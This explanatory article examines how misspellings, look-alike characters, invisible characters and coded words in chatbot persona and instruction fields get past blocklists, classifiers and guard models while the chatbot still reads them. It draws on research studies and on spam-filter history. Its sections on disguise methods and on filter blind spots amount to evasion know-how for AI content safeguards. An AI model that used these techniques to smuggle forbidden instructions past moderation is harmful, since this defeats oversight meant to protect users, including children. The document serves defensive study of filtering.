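# Misspellings, look-alike characters and coded words in chatbot persona and instruction fields: why filters miss them and which defenses work

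## What are persona and instruction fields, and how are they checked?

Many chatbot services let people save text that shapes every later conversation. A teacher can save the fact that she teaches third grade, and a hobbyist can create a short-tempered lighthouse keeper and publish the character for strangers to talk to. The service supplies the saved text to the language model (the program that writes the replies) in each conversation. This saved text is called persistent configuration input, and the part that gives a chatbot its name, character, backstory or greeting is the persona field.

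Companies screen saved text because it can ask for things their rules forbid, such as sexual content about children or encouragement of self-harm. Some users try to evade the screening by misspelling a forbidden word, replacing a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet, or using an agreed code word. The filter often misses these disguised words even though the chatbot still understands them. How often this happens depends on the field, when the text is checked, and the kind of filter.

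### The fields

OpenAI added custom instructions to ChatGPT in July 2023. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023) gives the example of a teacher who no longer has to repeat in every lesson-plan request that she teaches third-grade science. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the longer text fields hold up to 1,500 characters and apply to all chats.

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT configured for one purpose. Its author might name it "Weeknight Soups", describe it as "Quick soups from whatever is in the fridge", and instruct it to ask about allergies before it suggests a recipe. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* explains that people see the name and description in search results and in the GPT Store, the public catalog, while the instructions apply to every conversation. The user's own custom instructions do not apply to GPTs, according to OpenAI's *GPTs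 in ChatGPT*. Personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, and OpenAI has scheduled their standard retirement for December 11, 2026. The replacement, described in OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, keeps saved instructions as "skills" inside plugins.

Persona platforms are sites where users write characters for other users to chat with. One platform can hold hundreds of thousands of characters, according to *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026). JanitorAI's creation form, described in *The Basics*, is fairly typical. It has fields for a name, a public biography, a "Personality" section covering traits, appearance and backstory (many sites call this the definition), an optional scenario, and an initial message that greets the visitor.

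Only some of these fields affect the chatbot. JanitorAI's biography is for human readers and is never sent to the model. Storychat, another persona platform, makes the same distinction in its user guide, comparing the biography to a playbill and the definition to the actor's script. A forbidden word in the definition therefore influences the chatbot's replies, while one in the biography is only seen by people browsing. Wei and colleagues note that most platforms do not show visitors the full definition, so other users often cannot read the text that most influences the model.

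### Where the saved text enters the model's input

Before each reply, the service typically combines its own rules, the persona's definition and scenario, the greeting, and the conversation so far into one long text. The model reads all of it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has no separate place for the persona. JanitorAI calls the portion that should stay in view throughout a chat "permanent tokens" and advises authors to keep it under 2,500. That total includes the personality, the scenario, the chat memory, and any persona the visitor has written for himself.

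The greeting appears in the input as though the character had already said it. JanitorAI tells authors that most models will try to follow the greeting's pattern of speech and action, so it also serves as an example of the desired behavior.

OpenAI indicates only indirectly where custom instructions go in the model's input. It tells developers who want a similar effect in their own software to use a system message, a block of text that sets the model's behavior for a conversation, so custom instructions presumably occupy a similar position.

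### One persona, from typing to conversation

Suppose an author creates Old Marten, a lighthouse keeper who teaches knots. His biography reads "Keeper of a light on a northern coast". The definition describes him as gruff and patient, with a nine-year-old grandson who cannot yet tie a bowline. His greeting is "Mind the wet step. Have you brought rope?"

A save-time check screens text when its author saves or publishes it, which is the service's earliest chance to reject the text. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, covers four services between July and September 2025. One of them, the companion app Nomi, reported a save-time check that blocks certain keywords and descriptions so that users cannot create characters who present as minors. A crude check of this kind might block Old Marten because of the grandson.

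On many services, publishing a persona is a separate step, and a company can refuse to publish it while still letting the author use it privately. A company can also make a published persona harder to find. Chai, another companion app, told eSafety that it removes a character from its public feed and default search when its software flags the character as unsuitable for children. OpenAI lists limiting a GPT's presence in the GPT Store among its enforcement measures. These measures restrict who comes across the persona but can leave its text unchanged.

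Once a visitor opens a chat and asks how to tie a bowline, the service can carry out run-time checks, which screen the visitor's messages before the model answers and the replies before the visitor sees them. Practice varied widely among the companies that answered eSafety. Character.AI reported using tools on both messages and replies. Chub AI used only a list of keywords and phrases to catch requests for new child sexual abuse material. It did not screen messages for self-harm or pornography, and it had no tools for checking replies.

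User reports are the last check. In those three months Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and 642 about self-harm. It had 37 people working on trust and safety, while Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated staff. Users can report content only after they have seen it, and a visitor who cannot read Old Marten's definition can report only what the character says.

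### What companies disclose about their checks

OpenAI's 2023 announcement includes one sentence on the screening of custom instructions. It says the company's Moderation API, which scores text for harmful content, "is designed to help ensure instructions won't be saved" if they violate the usage policies, but it gives no success rate. OpenAI added that the model can also refuse or ignore instructions that would lead to replies that violate the policies. The current help page for custom instructions covers the character limit, data use and deletion, but not screening. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says the company runs automated tools over prompts, replies and uploads, but does not mention custom instructions.

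OpenAI says more about how it checks GPTs. It uses automated tools, including its moderation service, to judge whether a GPT is potentially problematic, and may then block its distribution. The builder can edit the configuration or appeal. While an appeal is pending, the builder may still be able to use the GPT privately but cannot edit, update or share it, according to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*. Other users can also report a GPT, and software and trained staff review the reports.

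These checks can flag harmless text. In *False-flag of GPT and unfair removal of GPT from GPT store*, the builder of a GPT for currency-market analysis says that OpenAI flagged it for hate or violence when he went to modify it, and reinstated it a few days after he complained. This is one person's account, but it suggests that an edit can trigger a new check.

OpenAI has a more elaborate procedure for plugins in its public directory. Software scans the descriptive text and skills in an uploaded package and lists its findings. The developer can submit the plugin only after the required skill scans finish, and a review team then decides whether to approve it. To change the descriptive text or skills, the developer must upload a new package. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* specifies that each version gets its own checks and review outcome.

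Among other large providers, Microsoft has published the closest equivalent, which covers the "declarative agents" that organizations can use to customize Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft validates an agent when its developer publishes or manually installs it, and again while the agent processes each user's prompt. It can reject an agent for reasons that include encouraging harmful acts, provoking arguments, attempting to bypass the model's guidelines and violating copyright. Microsoft gives the example of CityRanker, a travel assistant whose instructions include promoting cities known for extremist groups and suggesting that the user join those groups. The developer receives a message that the agent "might encourage harmful actions", and should then review its name, description and instructions.

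That message at least names a category. In *Declarative Copilot content violates Responsible AI guidelines*, Anonymous (2024), a developer following one of Microsoft's tutorials, reports getting an error that identified neither the field nor the rule. Vague errors frustrate honest developers, but precise ones would also help people evade the filter by showing them which word to change.

Persona platforms disclose less. JanitorAI's guide bans explicit images on character cards but does not describe any screening of the text boxes. eSafety's findings distinguish tools that check user prompts from tools that check replies, but apart from Nomi's keyword blocks and Chai's flags, they do not specify which tool, if any, checks a character's definition. The regulator did not test the companies' claims, and it withheld some details to protect public safety. Because companies rarely disclose which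 filter screens which field, much of the evidence on disguised words comes from comparable systems, such as email spam filters and online comment moderation, where researchers have been able to run tests.

### Blocklists, classifiers and guard models

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words or patterns. The filter compares the characters in the saved text with each entry and returns a match or no match. It runs quickly, and a moderator can see exactly why it flagged the text, but it can't use context to distinguish harmless uses of a word from harmful ones. If a platform bans the word "pineapple", the filter flags it in a recipe as well as in a threat.

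A classifier is a trained model that gives text a score for a category such as toxicity or spam. According to OpenAI's guide, its moderation models return an overall flag and, for each of 13 categories, a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means greater confidence. The company that uses the classifier decides what to do at which score. OpenAI advises treating the scores as signals for a policy, and warns that thresholds may need recalibration when it upgrades the underlying model. When a developer requests moderation scores along with a generated reply, the check covers the conversation but not the names and descriptions of the developer's tools, even though the model reads those descriptions and they are written in advance, like persona and instruction fields.

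A guard model is a language model that judges whether text breaks a safety policy. Wei and colleagues used one, MD-Judge, to grade the answers that characters on 16 platforms gave to 5,000 test questions. It reads a question and its answer, then returns a rating from 1 to 5 (3 and above counts as unsafe), one of 16 categories of harm, and a paragraph of reasons. They used it for research after the conversations had ended, but a platform could use the same kind of model to check a persona or instruction field before saving it. Each check would take more computation than a blocklist check. A guard model can also return only a score, so the distinction between guard models and classifiers is blurry.

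### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can fail in two directions. A false positive is harmless text that it flags, like the currency GPT. Recall is the share of violating text that it does flag. Take an invented platform with 10,000 saved personas, of which 100 break the rules:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating personas | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless personas | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
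| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is 80%, or 80 of the 100 violations. Only 2% of the harmless personas are flagged, but they make up 198 of the 278 flags, about seven in ten. Because violations are rare, even a low false positive rate leaves reviewers with mostly false alarms. A stricter threshold would catch some of the 20 missed violations, but it would usually flag more harmless personas like Old Marten too.

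Suppose that 30 of the 80 authors whom the filter caught disguise a word and get through. Recall drops to 50%, but the overall error rate (wrong decisions divided by all decisions) rises only from 2.2% to 2.5%. A filter that flagged nothing would have an error rate of 1%. This matters because eSafety asked the four companies for error rates. Chub AI had none. Nomi no longer recorded them for some tools and did not know them for others, and Chai answered with "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI said its monitoring did not translate into an error rate, but that it measured recall and precision (the share of flagged text that actually breaks the rules), among other things. eSafety's findings include no figures for either.

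### Three kinds of disguise

Altered spelling visibly changes a word. A persona writer types "pinapple", or puts a space or a full stop between the letters, and trusts people to recognize the word.

Changing a word's characters can leave it looking exactly the same. Computers store each character as a code point, the number that the Unicode standard assigns to it. The Latin letter "a" is number 97, and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same in most typefaces is number 1072. Characters that look alike but have different code points are called homoglyphs. If the Cyrillic letter replaces the "a" in "pineapple", a reader sees the same word, but the string no longer matches "pineapple" on a blocklist. Inserting invisible characters between the letters has a similar effect.

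Coded vocabulary replaces a word with other ordinary words, so it needs no misspellings or look-alike characters. For example, a group that expects the platform to block "pineapple" starts to write "the spiky guest" instead. On social media, the term "algospeak" covers both coded terms and deliberate respellings.

People mix these methods, but the remedies differ. A spelling corrector may recover "pineapple" from "pinapple". Normalization, which converts variant forms of text to one standard form, can in principle turn the Cyrillic letter back into a Latin one. Neither helps with "the spiky guest", because the phrase contains no error to correct. A filter can catch it only with some information about how the group uses it.

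## Why can a respelled word fool the filter but not the chatbot?

Suppose a persona platform bans gambling promotion and puts "casino" on its blocklist. An author writes the word with one letter changed, the filter finds no match, and the saved persona chats about roulette with visitors. The filter and the chatbot received the same characters, but the filter compared or scored them as written, while the large language model behind the chatbot inferred the intended word.

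### Comparing characters

Software stores "casino" as six code points: 99, 97, 115, 105, 110 and 111. An exact-match blocklist searches the saved text for that sequence. Swapping in a Cyrillic "a" changes only one of the six numbers, but the sequence no longer matches, so the filter treats the disguised word like any unrelated word. Capital letters also have their own code points, which is why filters commonly convert text to lower case before comparing it.

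An invisible character, such as a zero-width space, adds a seventh number among the original six, so the search fails too.

Whether a human reviewer notices a look-alike character can depend on the font. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of hidden marks in text, compared how characters and their substitutes look in three fonts. Between 19% and 52% of the pairs looked identical, depending on the font. A swap that is obvious on the author's phone may therefore be unnoticeable on a moderator's screen, or the reverse. A look-alike character also doesn't prove bad intent, since such characters are widely used on social media, according to *Data interference* (2025), which examines how they distort language research.

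### Why a longer list does not help

A platform that adds disguised forms to its blocklist one at a time could have thousands to add for a single word. Suppose an author has three alternatives for each letter of "casino", such as a digit and two look-alikes. Each of the six positions then has four options, including the original letter, which makes 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 strings. Excluding the plain word leaves 4,095 disguised forms.

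If the author can also put a full stop, or nothing, in each of the five gaps between letters, the count rises to 4<sup>6</sup> × 2<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 131,071. With ten possible separators instead of one, it passes 659 million. Ordinary typing slips add to this. A single slip, such as leaving out a letter, adding one, swapping two neighbors or hitting a wrong key, can turn "casino" into 337 other strings, using only the letters a to z.

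A moderator who listed 1,000 forms a day would need more than four months to list all 131,071 forms of one word. A partial list helps little, because after the first 10,000 entries, an author who picks a form at random still has a 92% chance of picking one that is not on it. Each extra letter in the blocked word multiplies the total by eight.

Programmers can replace such a list with a single pattern that specifies the permitted characters for each position and an optional separator between them. The pattern covers all 131,071 forms, but it works only for alternatives that somebody thought of in advance, and it starts to match innocent text. A pattern that allows a space between any two letters finds "casino" in "I liked the music as I noted before", from the last letter of "music" to the first two of "noted". Requiring the match to begin and end at a word boundary removes that false positive,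 but an author can then evade the pattern by adding a letter to either end of the word.

### How one changed character breaks a token

Classifiers and guard models don't compare whole strings. Most of them read tokens, as chatbots do, and a changed character alters the tokens too.

Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, use a method called byte-pair encoding. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes how this method builds a vocabulary. It finds the pair of neighboring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges them into one new unit, and repeats. Common words end up as single tokens. Rare strings don't occur often enough to be merged, so the tokenizer builds them from short pieces.

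Suppose a toy tokenizer has learned five merges, in this order: "c" with "a", "i" with "n", "ca" with "s", "in" with "o", and "cas" with "ino". It turns "casino" into one token. If a Cyrillic look-alike replaces the "a", the first merge can't happen, because the tokenizer learned to join "c" to the Latin "a". The third and fifth merges depend on the first, so they fail too. Only "ino" still forms, and the word becomes four pieces: "c", the Cyrillic letter, "s" and "ino". The misspelling "cassino" becomes "cas", "s" and "ino". An invisible character in every gap between letters leaves at least eleven pieces.

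Tokenizers split even some correctly spelled words. In one model examined in *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), "unhappiness" becomes "unh", "app" and "iness", none of which is a meaningful part of the word. Typing errors make such splits more common. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives "porblem" and "reaspn" as examples of typos that can undo the merges a tokenizer has learned. *perturber* (2026), a service for testing models on altered text, includes typos because they break familiar words into fragments that are rare in a model's training data.

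Zychlinski and Kainan measured the effect on a 613-character English passage, which the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o split into 128 tokens. After they shifted every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage took 294 tokens. The average token shrank from 4.8 characters to 2.1, and they propose treating such a drop as a sign of disguised text. But one disguised word barely changes the average. A full 1,500-character custom instruction would have about 313 tokens at the normal rate, and splitting a single word into four tokens would lower the average only from 4.79 characters to 4.75. For mostly clean text, they therefore slide a window of a few tokens along the text and measure the average within each window.

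### What a classifier has learned

A classifier's score depends on which tokens appeared with which labels in its training examples. Suppose a very simple gambling classifier gives "casino" a weight of 3 and "tonight" a weight of 0, and starts from −2 because most text has nothing to do with gambling. The total for "casino tonight" is −2 + 3 + 0 = 1, which the usual formula, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) where x is the total, converts to a score of 0.73. The classifier flags the phrase if its threshold is 0.5.

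The disguised version contains the fragments "c", a Cyrillic letter, "s" and "ino". If these fragments didn't appear in training examples about gambling, their weights are close to zero, so the total stays at −2 and the score falls to 0.12. The classifier has no separate output for unusual text, so it gives the disguised version the same kind of low score as harmless text such as a soup recipe.

Modern classifiers take context into account instead of adding up separate weights, but they too learn from examples, most of which are unaltered text. *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) examined one such classifier, ArguGPT, which separates human essays from AI-written ones. The classifier turns each text into a long list of numbers that represents its content, then uses that list to classify the text. Plotted on a plane, the unaltered human and machine texts formed two clearly separate groups.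 After Creo and Pudasaini replaced 10% of the characters with homoglyphs, the texts formed a third group, away from both, in which human and machine writing were mixed together. The last stage of the classifier had learned to separate the first two groups and had no basis for sorting the third.

Different filters err in different directions. Creo and Pudasaini tested seven detectors of AI-written text, and on average their verdicts ended up no better than chance. Five drifted toward labeling everything human-written. The other two did the same when few characters were replaced, but labeled almost everything AI-generated when more were. A content filter that behaved like those two would catch heavily disguised text, but it would also flag harmless text containing unusual characters.

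### A measurement from October 2026

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, measured how fast the damage grows. Their detector of AI-written text was built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often adapt for classification. It caught every machine-written test sample when the spelling was intact. Creanga and Dinu then replaced a growing share of the characters with homoglyphs.

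| Characters replaced | Average number per text | Samples that escaped | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

Changing about fifteen characters was enough for one sample in eight to escape detection. The escape rate levelled off near 41% once each character had a 20% chance of being replaced. One likely reason is that about three in four six-letter words already contained a replaced character at that point, so further replacements altered few additional words.

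In the last two columns, the share of samples that escaped and the mean score add up to about 1. Where 13% of the samples escaped, the mean score was 0.87, and where 41% escaped, it was 0.59. This would happen if almost every sample scored close to 1 or close to 0. If so, altering the text reversed the detector's result on some samples and barely changed its score on the rest. A platform that sends only borderline scores to human reviewers would then catch few of the samples that escaped.

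The detector also flagged 76.3% of formal human texts as machine-written at the same threshold, so the 59% that remained flagged does not show that it could identify the words despite the homoglyphs.

These percentages don't apply to filters for persona fields, because recognizing AI-written text is a different task from finding forbidden content. But Creanga and Dinu attribute their result to common tokens turning into rare or unknown ones, which the detector's learned statistics don't cover, and a classifier for gambling or abuse that reads tokens has the same weakness. Fooling that classifier may take even fewer changes, because a verdict about forbidden content can depend on one word. When Creanga and Dinu tried swapping individual words for other ordinary words, they found no worthwhile swap in 49 of 50 samples, which suggests that their AI-text detector relied on the text as a whole.

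### Why the chatbot still understands

The chatbot receives the same broken tokens, but this matters less than researchers expected. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could almost perfectly handle text with the letters scrambled within words.

The most thorough test so far comes from Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*. They took grade-school math word problems from a public collection, GSM8K, damaged the wording, and checked whether models still got the right answer. They damaged it in three ways:

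- **Typos.** Each selected word lost a letter, had another replaced by a similar one, had two neighbors swapped and gained a random letter, so it had four errors at once.
- **Shuffling.** All the letters of each selected word went into random order. One problem began "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi" (a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber).
- **Invisible characters.** One, two or three of them followed every visible character, spaces included. A person sees no change at all.

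The typos and the shuffling affected 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the words with three or more letters. Numbers written as digits stayed intact. The models came from three families, DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Llama, and the Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table shows the percentage of problems that some of these models solved.

| Model | Clean text | Typos, 30% of words | Typos, all words | Shuffled, 30% | Shuffled, all | 1 invisible per character | 3 invisible per character |
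|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 85.7 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 95.8 | 62.0 | 5.5 | 83.0 | 62.2 | 53.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 79.8 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 93.2 | 45.9 | 2.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 0.7 |
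| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 26.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, solved nine in ten problems when the letters in every longer word were shuffled. People find such text almost unreadable. Typos did more harm than shuffling, because deleting or replacing a letter removes information, while shuffling keeps all the letters. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) had also found that adding, deleting and replacing characters hurt older models more than rearranging them.

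Someone trying to get "casino" past a filter changes a word or two, not every word in the field, and seldom makes four errors in one word. When Zhuo and colleagues tested one kind of typo at a time, none reduced the model's performance by more than about 40%, even with every eligible word affected. The table therefore understates how well a large model understands the disguises that matter here. In another respect it may overstate the models' ability, because GSM8K has been public since 2021 and a model that has seen a problem in training may recognize it from a few surviving words. A model is unlikely to have seen a user's own persona in training.

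A misspelling usually changes both a word's characters and the way the tokenizer splits it. Zhuo and colleagues tested the second effect alone by keeping the spelling intact and forcing the tokenizer to split every word into single letters. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters still solved 91.4% of the problems, against 94.1% with normal tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved 88.3%, against 93.6%. Splitting words at random places lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Broken tokens alone therefore have little effect on a large chatbot's accuracy. Most of the loss in the table comes from characters that are missing, wrong or extra.

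The model recovers the original text in two places, one of which is visible in its reply. When an invisible character followed each visible one, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rewrote the problem without them in about two thirds of its answers. It was right in 49.6% of those answers, compared with 33% of the rest. Telling it to remove the meaningless characters before answering raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and one worked example raised it to 78.8%.

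Given "t", "h" and "e" with invisible characters in between, the model wrote "the" as a single token, so it must have recovered the word before it began to write, rather than cleaning up the text letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that most of the recovery happens inside the network, as the text passes through its layers, and they explain it differently for each kind of damage. With invisible characters, some parts of the attention mechanism (which lets the model combine information from different positions) concentrate on the visible letters. When the letters within a word are shuffled, they are still close together, so the model can treat them as a set. With typos, it has to rely on the surrounding words, which explains why accuracy collapses once those have typos too. Zhuo and colleagues present this as a first attempt, not a full theory. The recovery also has limits. Their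 Qwen3 model solved 67.1% of the problems when all the invisible characters were of one kind, but 2.2% when they came from a pool of 256 kinds.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found more direct evidence for the internal step. They fed three smaller models questions split into single letters and examined the hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes for each position at each layer. For each hidden state, they found the five tokens in the model's vocabulary whose own numbers were closest to it. In a question about natural gas, they counted "gas" as recovered if it was among the five closest tokens for any letter. At the best layer, Google's Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the original tokens, and the other two models recovered between 51% and 71%.

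A recovered word might be a by-product that the model never uses. So Yang and colleagues removed it. For each hidden state h and the direction w that stands for the word, they subtracted the part of h that points along w:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩w

When they did this from the early layers onward, the models answered far fewer questions correctly. Doing it from the later layers onward made little difference, presumably because the model had already used the word. Preventing letters of the same word from exchanging information in the first few layers also reduced recovery.

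The share of recovered words does not predict accuracy very well across models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B recovered only about half and lost between 2 and 9 percentage points of accuracy, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B recovered more and lost over 30. Yang and colleagues found that, within one family, models that recover more words in the early layers cope better with broken tokens, but no single design feature explained the differences between families. Llama's loss is a warning for platforms because models of about that size are cheap and therefore attractive as filters. The loss came from broken tokens alone, with every letter correct.

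### Look-alikes that chatbots miss

Chatbots do not always recover altered text, but ChatGPT and Gemini did in a test reported in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026). Alexander, Juneja and colleagues wanted to stop students from pasting homework into the two chatbots, and first tried replacing characters with homoglyphs. This failed because both chatbots correctly answered a textbook question on irrational numbers even when nearly every character had changed and people had trouble reading it.

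They then found individual homoglyphs, mostly for digits, that a chatbot could not identify when asked about them directly. They used these to alter 69 homework questions. Each chatbot eventually gave a wrong answer to every question, after fewer than two attempts on average. In one question, a jug that holds 8 gallons in the textbook became a 6-gallon jug, with the 6 in an unusual form. Gemini did not read the symbol and solved the problem with the textbook's 8 gallons instead.

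This result does not necessarily contradict the high scores that Zhuo and colleagues report, because the two studies altered different things. Words contain more letters than a reader needs. If one character of "casino" is unreadable, a reader can still identify the word from the other five and a mention of roulette. A digit is harder to recover. If the number of cups in a soup recipe is unreadable, the rest of the recipe may fit either six or eight. Alexander and colleagues also kept only the homoglyphs that had already failed a test, and tried again when an altered question did not work. Their result shows that chatbots have blind spots that a determined person can find, but it does not measure how often an ordinary look-alike in an ordinary word defeats a chatbot. Their own first attempt suggests that this is rare.

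### What a successful evasion requires

A disguised instruction works only if the filter misses its meaning and the chatbot recovers it. If the filter recovers the meaning too, the platform can reject the text. If neither does, the text is nonsense to the chatbot and has no effect on the conversation. Even when both conditions are met, the chatbot may refuse the instruction, as OpenAI says its model can.

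A heavier disguise makes the filter more likely to miss a word, but it also makes the chatbot more likely to misunderstand it. An evader needs a disguise heavy enough to get past the filter but light enough for the chatbot to read. The range of disguises that work is wider when the chatbot is much better than the filter at reading disguised words.

The scores from Zhuo and colleagues give a rough idea of that width, if the smallest Qwen3 model stands in for an inexpensive filter and DeepSeek-Reasoner for the chatbot. On clean text, the Qwen3 model solves 59.0% of the math problems and DeepSeek-Reasoner solves 94.4%. Adding one invisible character per visible one cuts those scores to 0.5% and 88.5%, so the small model fails almost completely while the large one loses about six points. With four errors in every longer word, the scores are 0.6% and 16.0%, so the large model usually fails too.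 Solving a math problem is harder than noticing a forbidden word, so a real filter of that size might do better than 0.5%. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) also found that larger models keep more of their accuracy under typos than smaller ones.

An exact-match blocklist cannot recover the original word from a disguised one, so it misses even the slightest disguises, which are also the ones a chatbot reads most easily.

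### Would a filter as capable as the chatbot close the gap?

A filter that understands disguised text as well as the chatbot does would close much of the gap, but equal average ability is not quite enough. If each understands 90% of disguised texts and they fail on the same 10%, the chatbot can't understand any text the filter misses. If their failures are unrelated, the filter misses a tenth of the texts the chatbot understands, so 9% of all disguised texts get past the filter and are understood by the chatbot. The best way to make them fail on the same texts is to use the same model for both jobs.

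Even then, the filter and the chatbot may interpret the same word differently because they process it with different surrounding text. A check run when the persona is saved covers only the persona field, while the chatbot processes that field together with the service's rules, the greeting and whatever the visitor has typed. Surrounding text can make a difference, as the jump from 43.4% to 78.8% with a single worked example shows. The platform can give the filter useful context too, by telling it to expect disguised words and to write out the clean text before judging it.

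A model can also understand a text without flagging it. Safety training teaches a model which requests to reject, but it may include few examples with unusual spelling. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) uses the term "mismatched generalization" for the result, which is that a model is more likely to handle a request unsafely the further the request is from what the model saw in safety training. A guard model could therefore work out that "c.a.s.i.n.o" means casino and still let it through. A later section covers tests of how often this happens.

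Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no filter that uses much less computation than the model can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a known, long stretch of computation to solve. One kind requires squaring a number over and over, with no known shortcut. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in the puzzle and puts the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has time to solve the puzzle and find the instruction, but a significantly faster filter can't even detect that something is hidden.

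The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and its proof uses a model that Ball and colleagues constructed for the purpose and describe as possibly contrived. Unlike a time-lock puzzle, a respelled "casino" takes very little computation to undo, as the large models show. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why blocklists fail, and it gives no reason to put off better filters for misspellings. It does rule out a general guarantee, because however good a filter that uses little computation becomes at undoing known disguises, some model and some prompts could still defeat it.

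Ball and colleagues set aside the case of a filter as powerful as the model because somebody would have to make sure that the filter classified text correctly, and because anyone who had such a filter might as well use it as the chatbot. The first reason also applies to persona fields, but the second is weaker there. A platform that uses one model for both jobs pays only for the extra processing, and checking saved text adds very little. If 10,000 conversations use one persona, the chatbot processes the definition at least 10,000 times, and checking it with the same model when it is saved adds one more pass, plus another after each edit. Screening every message in those conversations with a model of that size would cost far more.

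## What happened when spammers and abusive commenters changed their spelling?

Email providers faced disguised words about twenty years before chatbot platforms did. Spammers misspelled words that marked their messages as spam, and added innocent words to outweigh the remaining suspicious ones. Researchers later found that both methods also worked on software that scores online comments for abuse. Email filters coped partly by also checking who had sent a message and where its links led.

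### How early spam filters weighed words

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to recognize spam. One rule, which looked for the word "click", caught 79.7% of his spam and flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes the program he used instead, which learned the telltale words from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones.

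The program gives each word a probability:

p = s / (s + 2g)

Here s is the number of times the word occurs in spam divided by the number of spam messages, and g is the same figure for legitimate mail. Graham doubled g to make false positives less likely. He also kept p between 0.01 and 0.99, and set it to 0.4 for words the program had rarely or never encountered, because he reasoned that an unfamiliar word probably doesn't indicate spam.

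When a message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities, p, are furthest from 0.5. It multiplies the values of p to get a, multiplies the values of 1 − p to get b, and computes a / (a + b). Graham treated a message as spam if the result was above 0.9. These filters are called Bayesian, after Bayes' rule for combining evidence.

Suppose "casino" occurs 400 times in the spam and 4 times in the legitimate mail. Then s is 0.1, g is 0.001 and p is 0.98. A new message contains "casino", "bonus" (0.95) and "knitting" (0.05), and nothing else of interest. "Bonus" and "knitting" cancel out, so the message scores 0.98 and the filter blocks it. If the spammer respells "casino" in a way the filter has never seen, that word's probability drops to 0.4, so the message scores 0.4 and reaches the inbox.

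A respelled word soon stops getting past the filter. After it has appeared about five times in mail that users marked as spam, it gets the maximum score of 0.99, because nobody uses it in legitimate mail. The message then also scores 0.99, slightly more than it did with the correct spelling. Graham therefore expected misspelling to backfire on spammers. His filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and had no false positives, but he tested it only on his own mail.

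### Misspelled spam

Spammers got around this by changing their misspellings often. For *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (2005), Lee and Ng collected 606 lines of real spam containing 849 disguised words. Half had extra characters inserted, about a third were misspelled, a fifth had characters replaced and 8% had altered spacing. Some words were disguised in several ways. Lee and Ng say people have little difficulty reading such words, but they did not test this.

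A Bayesian filter can learn any one of these spellings from a few examples, but Lee and Ng thought the filter was unlikely to see them all in a reasonable time. Handwritten patterns did not solve the problem either, and a tool that generated patterns for SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, missed 6 of Lee and Ng's 12 sample disguises. Lee and Ng's program tried to recover the intended word before filtering and restored 94% of the disguised words.

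### Padding with innocent words

A spammer can also leave the suspicious words unchanged and add innocent ones. A Bayesian filter's calculation, when written with logarithms, is a sum of word weights, as in the simple gambling classifier in the previous section. Words that are more common in legitimate mail than in spam have negative weights, and enough of them will cancel any positive weight.

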